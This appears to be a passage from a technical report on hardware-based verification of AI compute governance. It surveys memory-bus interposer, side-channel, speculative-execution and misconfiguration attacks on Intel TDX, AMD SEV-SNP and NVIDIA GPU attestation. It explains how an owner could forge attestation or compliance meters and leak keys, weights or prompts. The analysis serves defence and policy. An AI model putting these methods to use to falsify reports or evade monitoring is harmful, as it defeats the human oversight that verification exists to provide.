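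Ansari thinks this design's transistor budget looks too tight, because protection against glitches and against power and electromagnetic leaks takes up considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals. This is a fair criticism of the published figure, but a weaker one of the idea itself. Protection against leaks exists to hide secrets, and a block that only checks signatures has none, so the main design chiefly needs the glitch protection. The blocks could also be larger. If each were ten times larger, 1,000 of them would still take up only 0.5% of an H100, though 10,000 would take up 5%, which a chip maker would certainly resist. The objection is stronger against the alternative designs, which do hold secrets.

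The two approaches also serve different purposes. The blocks can stop a smuggled chip from working, but they cannot give a verifier evidence of what a licensed chip has computed. The guarantee processor can, but its security depends on one perimeter and one key. Ansari calls this a single point of failure, while noting that one perimeter is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks. A chip could use both approaches, and Petrie lists enclosures among the defences for the blocks.

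Neither design is close to deployment. In a 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues announced a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, but they did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a flexHEG prototype that measures the accelerator's power use from outside. In April 2026, Ansari still rated both designs as requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that retrofitted flexHEG parts could reach data centres in two to four years if integration goes smoothly. The security blocks must be built into the AI chip itself, and chips with new built-in features would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work to displace older chips at the frontier. Until then, verifiers have to rely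 on the confidential computing features of chips already on sale, which have no such enclosure.

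## Attacks on encrypted memory with a device on the memory bus

In a server that hosts AI chips, the CPU and its main memory are separate components joined by wires called the memory bus. A confidential virtual machine keeps almost everything it uses in that memory, including its program, its data and many of its keys. Anyone who can open the server can put a device called an interposer between the CPU and a memory module, so the CPU encrypts the data it sends to memory and decrypts it on return. In 2025 and 2026, researchers with cheap home-built interposers showed that this encryption lacks guarantees that attestation depends on.

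### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Suppose a compliance program in a confidential virtual machine counts the work done by a group of GPUs. The rule allows 1,000 units, and the program keeps the running total, currently 900, in encrypted memory.

*Confidentiality* means that nobody watching the bus can learn the total. *Integrity* means that the CPU notices if anyone replaces the total with data it did not write at that address. *Freshness* means that the CPU always reads back the latest version it wrote. The owner might attempt a *replay*, recording the encrypted total when it stands at 100 and putting the recording back once the total reaches 900. The old data came from the CPU and belong at that address, so they decrypt correctly and pass an integrity check, and the program resumes counting from 100. Only a freshness check can detect that the data are out of date.

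Confidentiality matters least in this example, because an owner does not need to read the total to falsify it. But confidentiality matters a great deal if the memory contains a signing key.

### Why repeated ciphertexts give data away

Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a close relative. The method mixes the memory address into the encryption, so the same value produces different *ciphertext*, or encrypted data, at different addresses. But the encryption is *deterministic*, meaning that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

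In a hypothetical example, a memory location records whether a model's safety filter is on (1) or off (0), and two letters represent each ciphertext.

| Time | Value written | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0 | QX |
| 09:00 | 1 | MB |
| 11:30 | 0 | QX |
| 14:00 | 1 | MB |

An observer without the key can see that the 11:30 value matches the one at start-up. An observer who also knows that the program always starts with the filter off can infer that QX means "off" and MB means "on". From then on, the observer can tell from the encrypted value whether the filter is on.

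In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2026) describes this as building a dictionary, with a separate one for each 16-byte block of memory. A dictionary is little use for random data, because 16 bytes can take far too many values. But cryptographic software often has blocks that can take only a few values, and these are vulnerable. To make a signature, for example, a program may prepare a table of 16 numbers and use them in an order that depends on a secret. An observer who has learned what each number looks like when encrypted can tell which one the program is using. Each recognised number reveals four bits of the secret, since 2^4 = 16, so 64 of them reveal a 256-bit secret.

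### What Intel removed when it moved to servers

Deterministic encryption gave weaker protection than Intel's earlier design. SGX, the company's older TEE, protects part of a single program, called an *enclave*, and first appeared on desktop and laptop chips. On those chips, its memory encryption provided all three guarantees. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an Intel paper first published in 2021, explains why the server version does not provide all three.

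The original design gives every block of memory a version number that changes with each write. An attacker could replay old version numbers along with old data, so a second layer of numbers protects the first, a third protects the second, and so on. The top layer is small enough to stay inside the processor, where an interposer cannot reach it. Each layer added to this structure, called an integrity tree, lets it protect eight times as much memory.

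The server version raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of 2,048. Each layer of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight, so the tree would have needed four more layers (8^3 = 512 and 8^4 = 4,096), or far more storage on the processor. The processor has to fetch and check the relevant numbers in the tree before it can trust the data, unless they are already in its cache. Johnson and colleagues concluded that this used too much memory and bandwidth, and Intel removed the tree. Without it, each memory access has only a small delay for encryption.

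Intel's newer TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, uses the same kind of encryption in one of two modes. The default, *logical integrity*, relies mainly on rules inside the processor about which software may use which memory. The optional *cryptographic integrity* mode also attaches a short tag to each 64-byte line of memory and checks it when the processor reads the data back. Intel has rated how much protection each design offers against a physical attacker.

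| Guarantee | Original SGX | Servers, logical integrity | Servers, cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" confidentiality means that the encryption protects data from someone who sees the ciphertext only once, such as a thief who removes a memory module, but not from someone who watches it change. Johnson and colleagues stated this limit in 2021, four years before anyone exploited it cheaply on a server.

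### Two attacks on DDR4 memory

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the addresses on the bus were unencrypted, so an observer could follow which parts of memory a program used. It put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, which made the attack seem to require a well-funded laboratory.

Battering RAM, which researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed in September 2025, changed that. According to KU Leuven, their interposer for DDR4, an older generation of server memory, cost less than 50 euros. The attack exploited the memory encryption's lack of integrity and freshness protection. Before a server turns on its TEE, firmware checks that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The interposer behaves normally during this check and redirects addresses afterwards. The Hacker News (2025)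 reported that this lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory.

On Intel's SGX, the redirection also let the attacker read protected data. All enclaves on a server share one memory key, so an attacker's enclave can decrypt another enclave's data once the interposer redirects its memory accesses there. The attack also worked on AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD had already issued fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team, but those fixes could not stop an interposer that changes its behaviour after the check.

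WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, appeared at about the same time as Battering RAM and also targeted DDR4, but its equipment cost more. Its interposer only reads memory traffic, and the attack broke the confidentiality of the encrypted data. The team extracted SGX attestation keys by recognising repeated ciphertexts. The Hacker News (2025) quoted them as saying the keys would let an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

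Both attacks worked on DDR4 systems, while the servers that host current AI chips mostly use DDR5, so an owner could dismiss either result as a problem with older servers.

### TEE.fail and NVIDIA's GPU attestation

A few weeks later, in October 2025, the WireTap team published TEE.fail, which extended the listening attack to DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, a conference poster on the work, put the cost at under $1,000 and the skill required at a computer hobbyist's level. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned. The team also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors.

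Intel certifies a Provisioning Certification Key for every Intel server, and that key certifies the keys that sign attestations. Both SGX and TDX depend on it, and an Intel program uses it inside an enclave whose data pass through main memory. The attack recovered this key from a fully updated machine that Intel's attestation system rated as trusted. With the key, an attacker could sign a report that any software they chose was running inside TDX, even if it was running with no protection.

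The researchers' equipment covered only one of the server's many memory channels, so they needed control of the operating system to get the data they wanted onto that channel. A machine's owner always has that control, though a cloud technician might not.

On AMD's SEV-SNP, the team extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The attack worked even though OpenSSL's code is designed so that its timing does not depend on the key, and even though AMD's "ciphertext hiding" feature was on. That feature keeps the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but has no effect on a device attached to the bus. The key belonged to an application, and the poster does not describe the theft of an AMD attestation key.

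TEE.fail also defeated GPU attestation without tampering with a GPU. An NVIDIA GPU's attestation report does not cover the software that sends the GPU work, so a verifier depends on the CPU's confidential virtual machine for evidence about that software. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers calling these virtual machines the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's system.

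Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's report, they could pair it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer and present both as their own. A fresh random number in the request does not prevent this, because the attacker can forward the number to the other computer's GPU to sign. The team demonstrated this with two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. An AI company under a compliance rule could likewise keep a few GPUs in the approved state to answer the verifier while others did unreported work.

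Protecting the attestation key would not have been enough either. Secret Network, a blockchain system that keeps its data private, shares one master key among all the machines that validate its transactions. Without forging any attestation, the team took a key directly from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's private data. For compliance monitoring, the equivalent would be one shared key that signs usage reports for a whole fleet.

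### DDRop and the false measurement

An attacker who only observes the memory bus has to find a valuable secret in memory. The DDRop attack, disclosed in September 2026, instead interferes with what the memory contains. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that makes a DDR5 memory module discard selected writes without the CPU detecting it. When the CPU next reads the address, it gets the old data, which still decrypt correctly because the encryption does not guarantee freshness (that a read returns the most recently written data).

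DDR5's new command format had made Battering RAM's redirection impractical. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory bus, which a careful inspector might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. Installing the device takes minutes, and the attacker then works entirely through software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

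TDX relies on trusted Intel firmware, the TDX module, to control which memory each virtual machine can reach. The module keeps this information in encrypted tables in main memory. When it creates a new table, it first writes empty entries over the old contents of that memory. If DDRop discards those writes, the old contents remain, and the attacker can arrange in advance for them to decrypt into valid entries. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach memory that the module did not assign to it.

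That memory includes the module's record of the attacker's virtual machine, which contains the *launch measurement*, a fingerprint of the software that the machine started with. The attacker replaces it with the fingerprint of an approved program. When a verifier asks for evidence, the TDX module puts the false measurement into a properly signed report. The CPU is genuine and no key has leaked, but the virtual machine is running different software from the approved program.

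Cryptographic integrity mode does not prevent this forgery. Its tags depend on the virtual machine's key, and here the record and the attacker's changes to it use the same key. The tag on an old table entry is also still correct, because the CPU computed that tag when it wrote the entry.

The stronger mode protects better when an attacker targets somebody else's virtual machine. In the default mode, the researchers could scramble part of another machine's record, and each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on that machine's debug setting. They could then read its memory and restore the record, leaving the attestation unchanged. With cryptographic integrity on, data written under the wrong key fail the check. The mode therefore gives a cloud tenant useful protection against DDRop but gives a verifier almost none, because a prover forging compliance would attack its own virtual machine.

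DDRop also works against AMD's SEV-SNP, but De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel TDX.

### Memory inside the GPU package

A GPU's own memory is harder to reach. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. The very dense wiring between the stacks and the processor has no slot or socket where any of the interposers above could fit. An attacker would have to open the package and risk ruining a GPU worth tens of thousands of dollars.

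The H100's package protects the data moving between the chip and its memory, and cryptography adds little to that protection. The H100 does not encrypt its HBM, so an attacker who reached the wires while the chip was working could read the data directly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would use about 11% of the chip's computing power, which helps to explain why NVIDIA relies on the package.

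Secrets sent to the GPU also pass through the host's memory. The confidential virtual machine holds the keys for its encrypted connection to the GPU and usually receives the key that unlocks a protected model. Someone who reads those keys from the memory bus can decrypt the model without attacking the HBM. TEE.fail and DDRop show that an owner can also forge compliance without tampering with the GPU, by falsifying the CPU's attestation of the software that controls the GPU.

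### "Out of scope"

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these interposer attacks as flaws to fix. Responding to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) wrote that its memory encryption does not protect against such attacks, as it had stated in a 2021 paper, and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. It recommended cryptographic integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but the mode is available only on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which are newer than the DDR4 systems that Battering RAM targeted. Intel kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations.

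This position is defensible for cloud use, because a large provider already guards its buildings and TEEs still protect a tenant from remote attackers. When The Hacker News covered TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

But many customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the provider. Johnson and colleagues themselves described cloud companies that wanted to tell customers "you don't have to trust us". De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an interposer could get into a well-run data centre: a dishonest technician could install it, a supplier could fit it before delivery, or a government could compel the provider to allow it. The vendors' promise is adequate for a hospital worried mainly about a compromised hypervisor, but a tenant worried about any of these three routes needs more protection.

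The physical attacker that vendors exclude is the main threat when TEEs are used to verify compliance, since a prover can install an interposer in its own server at any time. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data, but a prover usually both runs the chip and controls the data. The vendors are honest about this exclusion, and because of it an ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP report cannot by itself show that a determined owner has complied with a rule.

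Vendors can design chips to resist physical attacks when they see a market. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its specialised Versal chips in November 2026, which it described as protection against "sophisticated physical attacks". Buyers of AI servers have not yet created similar demand, and a compliance rule might have to create it.

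### Restoring confidentiality

To stop an observer from recognising repeats, the encryption has to give a different result each time the CPU writes. The original SGX did this by including the version number. *Secure Scattered Memory*, a 2024 proposal for replay-resistant memory, gives the formula for such a scheme:

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES(address, version number)

Here ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and AES turns the address and version number into a string that looks random. Writing "filter off" twice now produces two unrelated ciphertexts, which would have defeated the dictionaries that WireTap and TEE.fail relied on.

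The scheme works only if a version number never repeats at the same address. If an attacker can restore an old number, the CPU may use the same random-looking string twice. Combining the two ciphertexts then cancels that string and reveals how the two plaintexts differ. A design that keeps version numbers in main memory therefore needs freshness to guarantee confidentiality.

Software can do something similar on existing machines by mixing new random data into sensitive blocks at every write. Intel warns that adding random data only once just makes the dictionary larger. Filling half of every 16-byte block with random data would double the memory needed, which may be acceptable for a few keys but hardly for a whole virtual machine.

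### Restoring integrity and freshness

An integrity check needs a tag for every line of memory. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode uses a tag of fewer than 30 bits and stores it in space that server memory normally uses for error-correcting codes. This avoids extra memory traffic, but it means the server can tolerate fewer memory faults. Operators of large AI clusters, where hardware faults already interrupt training, have a reason to leave the mode off.

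Freshness is more expensive, because the CPU has to remember something about every line that the attacker cannot roll back. In a scheme like the original SGX's, each 64-byte block has a 64-bit version number, which adds 8 bytes, or 12.5%. If every further layer is one-eighth the size of the one below, the total comes to

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7 ≈ 14%

of the protected memory. For a server with 1 terabyte, that is about 146 gigabytes before counting any tags, in addition to the time spent fetching version numbers. A tree of this kind would have caught the stale table entries that DDRop left behind.

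Researchers have proposed designs that reduce the slowdown from replay protection. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) uses secret sharing, which splits data into several pieces that reveal nothing separately, and reports a 10% slowdown compared with AES-XTS while resisting replay. Many people feared a much larger slowdown, but 10% would still be a noticeable loss for a cloud company that rents out computing time.

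*SecDDR* (2022) instead protects the connection between the CPU and the memory module. The module has its own secret key and proves its identity to the CPU each time the server starts. The two then agree on a shared key and a counter, which they use to authenticate their messages. If an interposer discards a write, their counters no longer match, and the CPU can detect this at a later exchange. This avoids a large tree, but it requires new memory modules with security circuits. The verifier also has to trust the module's manufacturer, and an owner might attack the module instead of the bus.

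An update cannot add any of these hardware changes to existing servers. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, new microcode (low-level CPU instructions that the manufacturer can update) cannot repair the memory encryption engine. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes.

### Vouching for the machine's surroundings

Until new hardware arrives, the cloud industry's main remedy is to prove who has physical control of a server. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does this with the unique identifier in each CPU. An organisation signs a certificate for the CPU identifier of every server it manages, and a tenant checks that the identifier in the attestation matches a certificate from an organisation it trusts. The check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests and works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors,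 and AMD can issue special attestation keys to registered cloud providers.

A certificate like this would stop an attacker from presenting a server in a garage as one in a major provider's data centre. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. When the certificate is used to verify compliance, the organisation managing the machine is also the party being checked, so the certificate would show only that this organisation vouches for its own server.

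The same technique could be more useful if the verifier issued the certificates. Inspectors could examine a server for interposers, seal it, and then sign a certificate for its CPU. A seal or casing around the whole server tray would put the memory bus inside the protected area, so an owner would have to break in to attach a device. Otherwise, as KU Leuven notes, Battering RAM can work without leaving any trace. Inspectors would have to examine the server before sealing it, because a supplier or the owner might already have installed an interposer. The certificate would also need an expiry date, because it would show only that the server was intact when the inspectors last saw it.

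## Side-channel, speculative-execution and other attacks that leave the machine closed

After inspectors have found no interposer in a server and sealed the tray, the owner still runs the hypervisor, chooses the BIOS (the firmware that configures the machine at start-up) and decides what else runs on the processor. Researchers with this kind of control have repeatedly broken into confidential virtual machines without touching the hardware, so these attacks leave the seal undamaged.

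Attacks that leave the machine closed belong to three families. A *side channel* is an unintended leak of information through timing, power use, emissions or shared hardware state. The protected program works correctly, but its secrets affect something an observer can measure. In *speculative execution*, a processor runs instructions before it knows they are needed, and attacks on this process can expose data that a correct program would never reveal. In a *misconfiguration attack*, privileged software changes the chip's settings so that a protection stops working, and the attacker then reads or rewrites protected memory directly.

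Side-channel and speculative-execution attacks reveal data without changing it, so an owner can use them to forge compliance only if they expose a signing key or similar secret. A misconfiguration attack can alter a protected program or its attestation without a stolen key.

### What an owner can do that an intruder cannot

The attacker in this research is usually another customer on the same cloud server. VMScape, an attack from ETH Zurich, shows how hard it is to attack from that position. It targeted QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines on the host. SC Media reported that the attack leaked 32 bytes per second, succeeded 43% of the time and took up to 13 minutes in total. It included finding QEMU's data in memory by trial and error.

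An owner has much better tools. The hypervisor manages the virtual machine's memory, so it can detect each time the machine accesses a particular 4-kilobyte page. According to *SNPeek* (2025), a toolkit for analysing such leaks, watching the processor's cache narrows the location to 64 bytes. The hypervisor can also interrupt the virtual machine after every instruction to take a measurement. Other programs would normally add noise to the measurements, but the owner can switch them off and run the same job a thousand times.

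An attacker does not always need laboratory equipment to measure a chip's power use, because many processors report it to the operating system. Picking up electromagnetic emissions requires an antenna, and shielding the facility helps only against attackers outside it.

Researchers attacked AMD's confidential virtual machines by interrupting a hidden program after each instruction and combining this with other side channels. In most cases, they recovered more than 70% of the program's code. The programs were in WebAssembly, a compact format that many languages can produce. A verifier should therefore not rely on a confidential virtual machine to keep its monitoring rules secret from the prover.

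Chip makers do not promise to stop this kind of observation. *SNPeek* notes that Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude leaks through page tables and caches from their threat models. AMD replied in its *SNPeek* bulletin that the demonstrated techniques were known, documented and out of scope. It gave a similar answer in its *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, which covers features that measure and divide the use of shared cache and memory bandwidth. Cloud operators need those features to stop one customer from slowing down another, but a malicious hypervisor can use them to watch a protected machine.

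### How a discarded calculation leaves a trace

A processor takes roughly a hundred times longer to fetch data from main memory than from its nearest cache. Processors avoid waiting by predicting what a program will do next and doing it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and continues from the correct point.

Suppose a program must pass a permission check before it can read a secret digit. While the check is under way, the processor reads the digit, which is 7, and uses it to fetch the seventh entry of a table. When the check fails, the processor discards the digit and the entry without passing either to any program, but a copy of the entry remains in the cache. Anyone who can time access to the table will find that the seventh entry arrives much faster than the rest, and can infer that the digit was 7.

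Researchers disclosed Spectre, the first well-known speculative-execution attack, in January 2018. It manipulates the processor's predictions so that a victim program briefly handles its own secrets in a way that leaves a trace the attacker can measure. Intel, AMD and Arm processors were all vulnerable because they relied on prediction for speed.

Foreshadow followed in August 2018 and was more damaging for attestation. It let an attacker read data inside SGX enclaves, including the attestation key that Intel's signing enclave used. With that key, an attacker could sign a report for an enclave that had never run. To protect users' privacy, Intel's signature scheme at the time hid which chip in a large group had signed a report, so a verifier could not trace a forged report to a particular machine. Intel issued microcode updates and new attestation keys, and later fixed the flaw in the hardware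 of newer processors.

Spectre attacks remain a problem after eight years of repairs. The VUSec research group disclosed another variant in September 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). It targets compilers that produce machine code while a program is running, which are part of web browsers, many programming languages and the operating system kernel.

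### SKYFALL

SKYFALL, an attack that a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, takes data from AMD's confidential virtual machines. It exploits a shortcut in the cache. Each piece of data could be in any of several slots, and checking them all would be slow, so the processor predicts the right slot from a short hash of the address. Two addresses can have the same hash, in which case the processor may briefly read someone else's data before the full address check corrects the mistake.

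AMD had disclosed a related group of flaws, Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025 and issued defences. Those attacks used hashes of *virtual addresses*, which ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes hashes for physical and internal addresses, which exposes other kinds of data to attack. It also identifies gaps in the existing defences. For example, when a virtual machine fails to start, part of its saved state stays in the cache without the usual clean-up.

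The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, which an owner has by default. On AMD EPYC server processors, the team recovered a virtual machine's saved register values and a disk-encryption key. It also read decrypted microcode updates, which AMD distributes encrypted, and data from System Management Mode, a highly privileged state that firmware uses. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team had changed the test machine's kernel to pause while the disk key was in the registers. The researchers say that in a real attack, a hypervisor could reach the same moment by stepping through the program. This is plausible because such stepping is an established technique, but the team did not demonstrate it here.

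AMD assigned the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers updated platform firmware in November, followed by fixes for embedded chips.

None of the demonstrations recovered AMD's attestation key. That key belongs to the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a separate security processor on the same chip, while SKYFALL reads the caches of the main cores. But the program that meters AI work runs on the main cores, where it also handles any key it uses to sign usage reports. An owner who obtained that signing key could forge these reports while the machine's attestation remained genuine.

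### Mior

Mior, which appeared in the same news reports as SKYFALL, makes AMD's security processor set up the memory protections incorrectly. It is not a side channel and does not depend on speculative execution.

AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a table of each memory page's owner and what that owner may do with the page. The PSP, AMD's security processor, fills in this table when the server starts. The PSP reaches main memory through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. Privileged software configures some of the fabric's routes.

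The ETH Zurich team redirected the PSP's requests to a graphics card under its control. The card could return the values written to it, so start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table in main memory remained uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself. *Mior* (2026) reports that the hypervisor could then read and modify a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. In one set of tests, the researchers switched on debugging for a virtual machine that prohibited it, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In another, they copied a harmless virtual machine's launch measurement into a malicious one, and the PSP signed a report describing the harmless software.

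This requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has. Controlling the BIOS is harder, because the team had to modify it to leave the routing settings unlocked. The researchers tested only an EPYC 9135, a processor from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable, but they had no machine with those chips whose BIOS they could change. An owner might face a similar obstacle on a server that accepts only BIOS versions signed by its manufacturer, unless the manufacturer cooperated.

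AMD lists a fix in its SEV firmware, also dated 12 August, and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in December. AMD's threat model explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted, so the company could not dismiss Mior the way it dismissed interposers.

Several earlier attacks had a similar effect by other means. *RMPocalypse* showed in 2025 that overwriting just 8 bytes of the same table during start-up was enough to compromise all of it. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde misrouted the PSP's writes so that they were lost. In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) instead changed a setting so that the PSP worked from outdated data in main memory while the main cores had newer values in their caches. The result resembles that of DDRop, the interposer that discards memory writes, but Staleus costs nothing and requires no device, only control of the hypervisor. It succeeded every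 time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors tested, and AMD accepted that it was in scope.

### Altering a program after its attestation

Attestation describes software at launch, so an owner might leave the measurement alone and interfere with the program later. The StackWarp attack does this on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. A program keeps a list, called the stack, of where to return after each subtask, and a register points to the current place in it. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) describes how privileged host software can shift that pointer inside a confidential virtual machine. The attacker can then control both the order in which the program runs and the data it uses, according to The Hacker News (2026).

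An owner could use this kind of attack to make an approved meter skip the instruction that adds to its total. The program would still match its approved measurement, and its signature on the wrong total would be valid.

A hypervisor can also attack a virtual machine by sending it interrupts, which make it stop what it is doing and run a short routine. In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) used unexpected interrupts to change values inside running programs on both AMD's and Intel's designs. The attack could get past a login check, for example. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the virtual machine's own software makes the harmful change.

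### Leaking a model and its users' conversations

The amount of data matters when the secret is an AI model. At VMScape's 32 bytes per second, a 32-byte encryption key takes one second to read, once the attacker knows where it is. The weights of a 400-gigabyte model would take

4 × 10^11 / 32 = 1.25 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 400 years. A leak a thousand times faster would still need almost five months. For a large model, then, the practical target is usually the key. An owner who already has the encrypted model on disk can use the key to decrypt all of it at full speed.

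An attacker can infer weights without copying them byte by byte. HyperTheft, published in 2024, recovered neural network weights from TEEs by tracking how encrypted memory changed as the network ran. AMD's design made this possible in software. Wilke explains in a doctoral dissertation that Intel's SGX and TDX stop the host's software from reading encrypted memory, while AMD's SEV-SNP stops it only from writing there. A hypervisor could therefore observe repeated ciphertexts without a device on the memory bus.

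Heracles, a 2025 attack by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, extended this approach. The hypervisor is allowed to move a virtual machine's pages to new addresses, and the processor re-encrypts them when it does. By choosing the addresses, the attacker can compare ciphertexts that would otherwise never match. AMD's ciphertext hiding removes what these software attacks rely on, although both of Mior's demonstrations worked with it turned on.

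HyperTheft's networks were far smaller than a frontier language model, and frontier models run mostly on GPUs. The paper is better evidence that weights can leak in principle than that anyone could steal a current commercial model this way.

Users' conversations with a model are easier to steal. TDXRay, a 2026 attack by researchers from UC San Diego, CISPA and Google, reconstructed word for word the prompts sent to a language model running inside Intel's TDX, without breaking any encryption. Before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or word fragment in a table. Different words are stored in different parts of the table, so the host can work out the text from the pattern of cache use. If an AI company moved its service into a TEE to satisfy a regulator, the host could still read its customers' prompts.

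Hardware for AI can introduce new leaks. Intel's recent server processors contain a matrix multiplication unit, AMX, which switches off some of its parts when they are idle. Turning them back on takes time, so the duration of a multiplication reveals something about what the program did before it. These delays can expose a model's internal state, including, for some models, which specialised sub-networks process each input. The delays may even be measurable from another computer over a network.

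There is less evidence about data-centre GPUs in confidential mode. On an older NVIDIA server with several GPUs, researchers showed that a program on one GPU could learn about a neural network on another through a shared cache. The BarraCUDA attack recovered weights from NVIDIA's small Jetson computers by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. Neither result transfers directly to an H100. When one confidential virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself, no spying program shares the GPU's caches, and the performance counters are off. The owner can still observe the flow of commands to the GPU and measure its power draw. Those signals are probably enough to distinguish training from ordinary use. It is not known whether they could also reveal a large model's weights, and the lack of a public attack does not show that a valuable model would be safe.

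### What patches can repair

Updates can fix many of the weaknesses above on machines already in use. Microcode updates can change how a processor executes certain instructions or make it flush its caches at the right moments, and firmware updates can lock a setting that the hypervisor used to control. Some weaknesses, however, depend on circuits or secrets that no update can change.

| Weakness | Remedy | Does it need new silicon? |
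|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Microcode and new attestation keys | No |
| StackWarp | Microcode or platform firmware | No |
| SKYFALL | Microcode and platform firmware | No |
| Mior | SEV firmware and platform firmware | No |
| Hypervisor reading AMD ciphertext | Ciphertext hiding | Yes, on chips older than Zen 5 |
| Page-table and cache leaks | Careful programming, which helps only in part | Yes, for a general solution |
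| Root key read from a chip's fuses | None | Yes |

The last row has a real example. In March 2026, a researcher extracted a root key for SGX from Gemini Lake, an Intel processor for inexpensive computers. The key is built into the chip's wiring, so Intel cannot replace it with an update.

A verifier also has to know whether the owner installed the patch, and attestation can help because the report includes version numbers. For StackWarp, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives the minimum microcode level that a verifier should look for in a report. The owner cannot easily lie about this level, since AMD's attestation key depends on the firmware versions as well as on the individual chip. A machine with old firmware therefore signs with a different key, which the verifier can refuse. If an attack like Foreshadow leaks a machine's key, updating the firmware also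 gives the machine a new key that the leak did not expose, though the verifier must still stop accepting the old one.

Timing is a bigger problem. AMD had microcode for StackWarp ready in July 2025, six months before the public announcement in January 2026, so a verifier could have required it well before most attackers learned of the flaw. Mior's details were public in November 2026, but AMD planned to send the platform firmware only in December to server makers, who then have to test it and pass it on. A regulator that rejected every unpatched machine on the day of disclosure would shut out honest operators who had no fix to install, but allowing two months would give dishonest operators that long to use a published attack. The regulator could ask for extra evidence during that period, such as inspections or network records, but it would have to arrange this in advance.

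The number of patches adds to the burden. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in the advisories that Intel and AMD published in November 2026. The vulnerabilities included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable. Installing a patch may also interrupt work. For three flaws in AMD's Turin processors, customers had to update their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines, according to *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026). An operator in the middle of a long training run has a legitimate reason to postpone such an interruption, which a cheating operator can use as an excuse.

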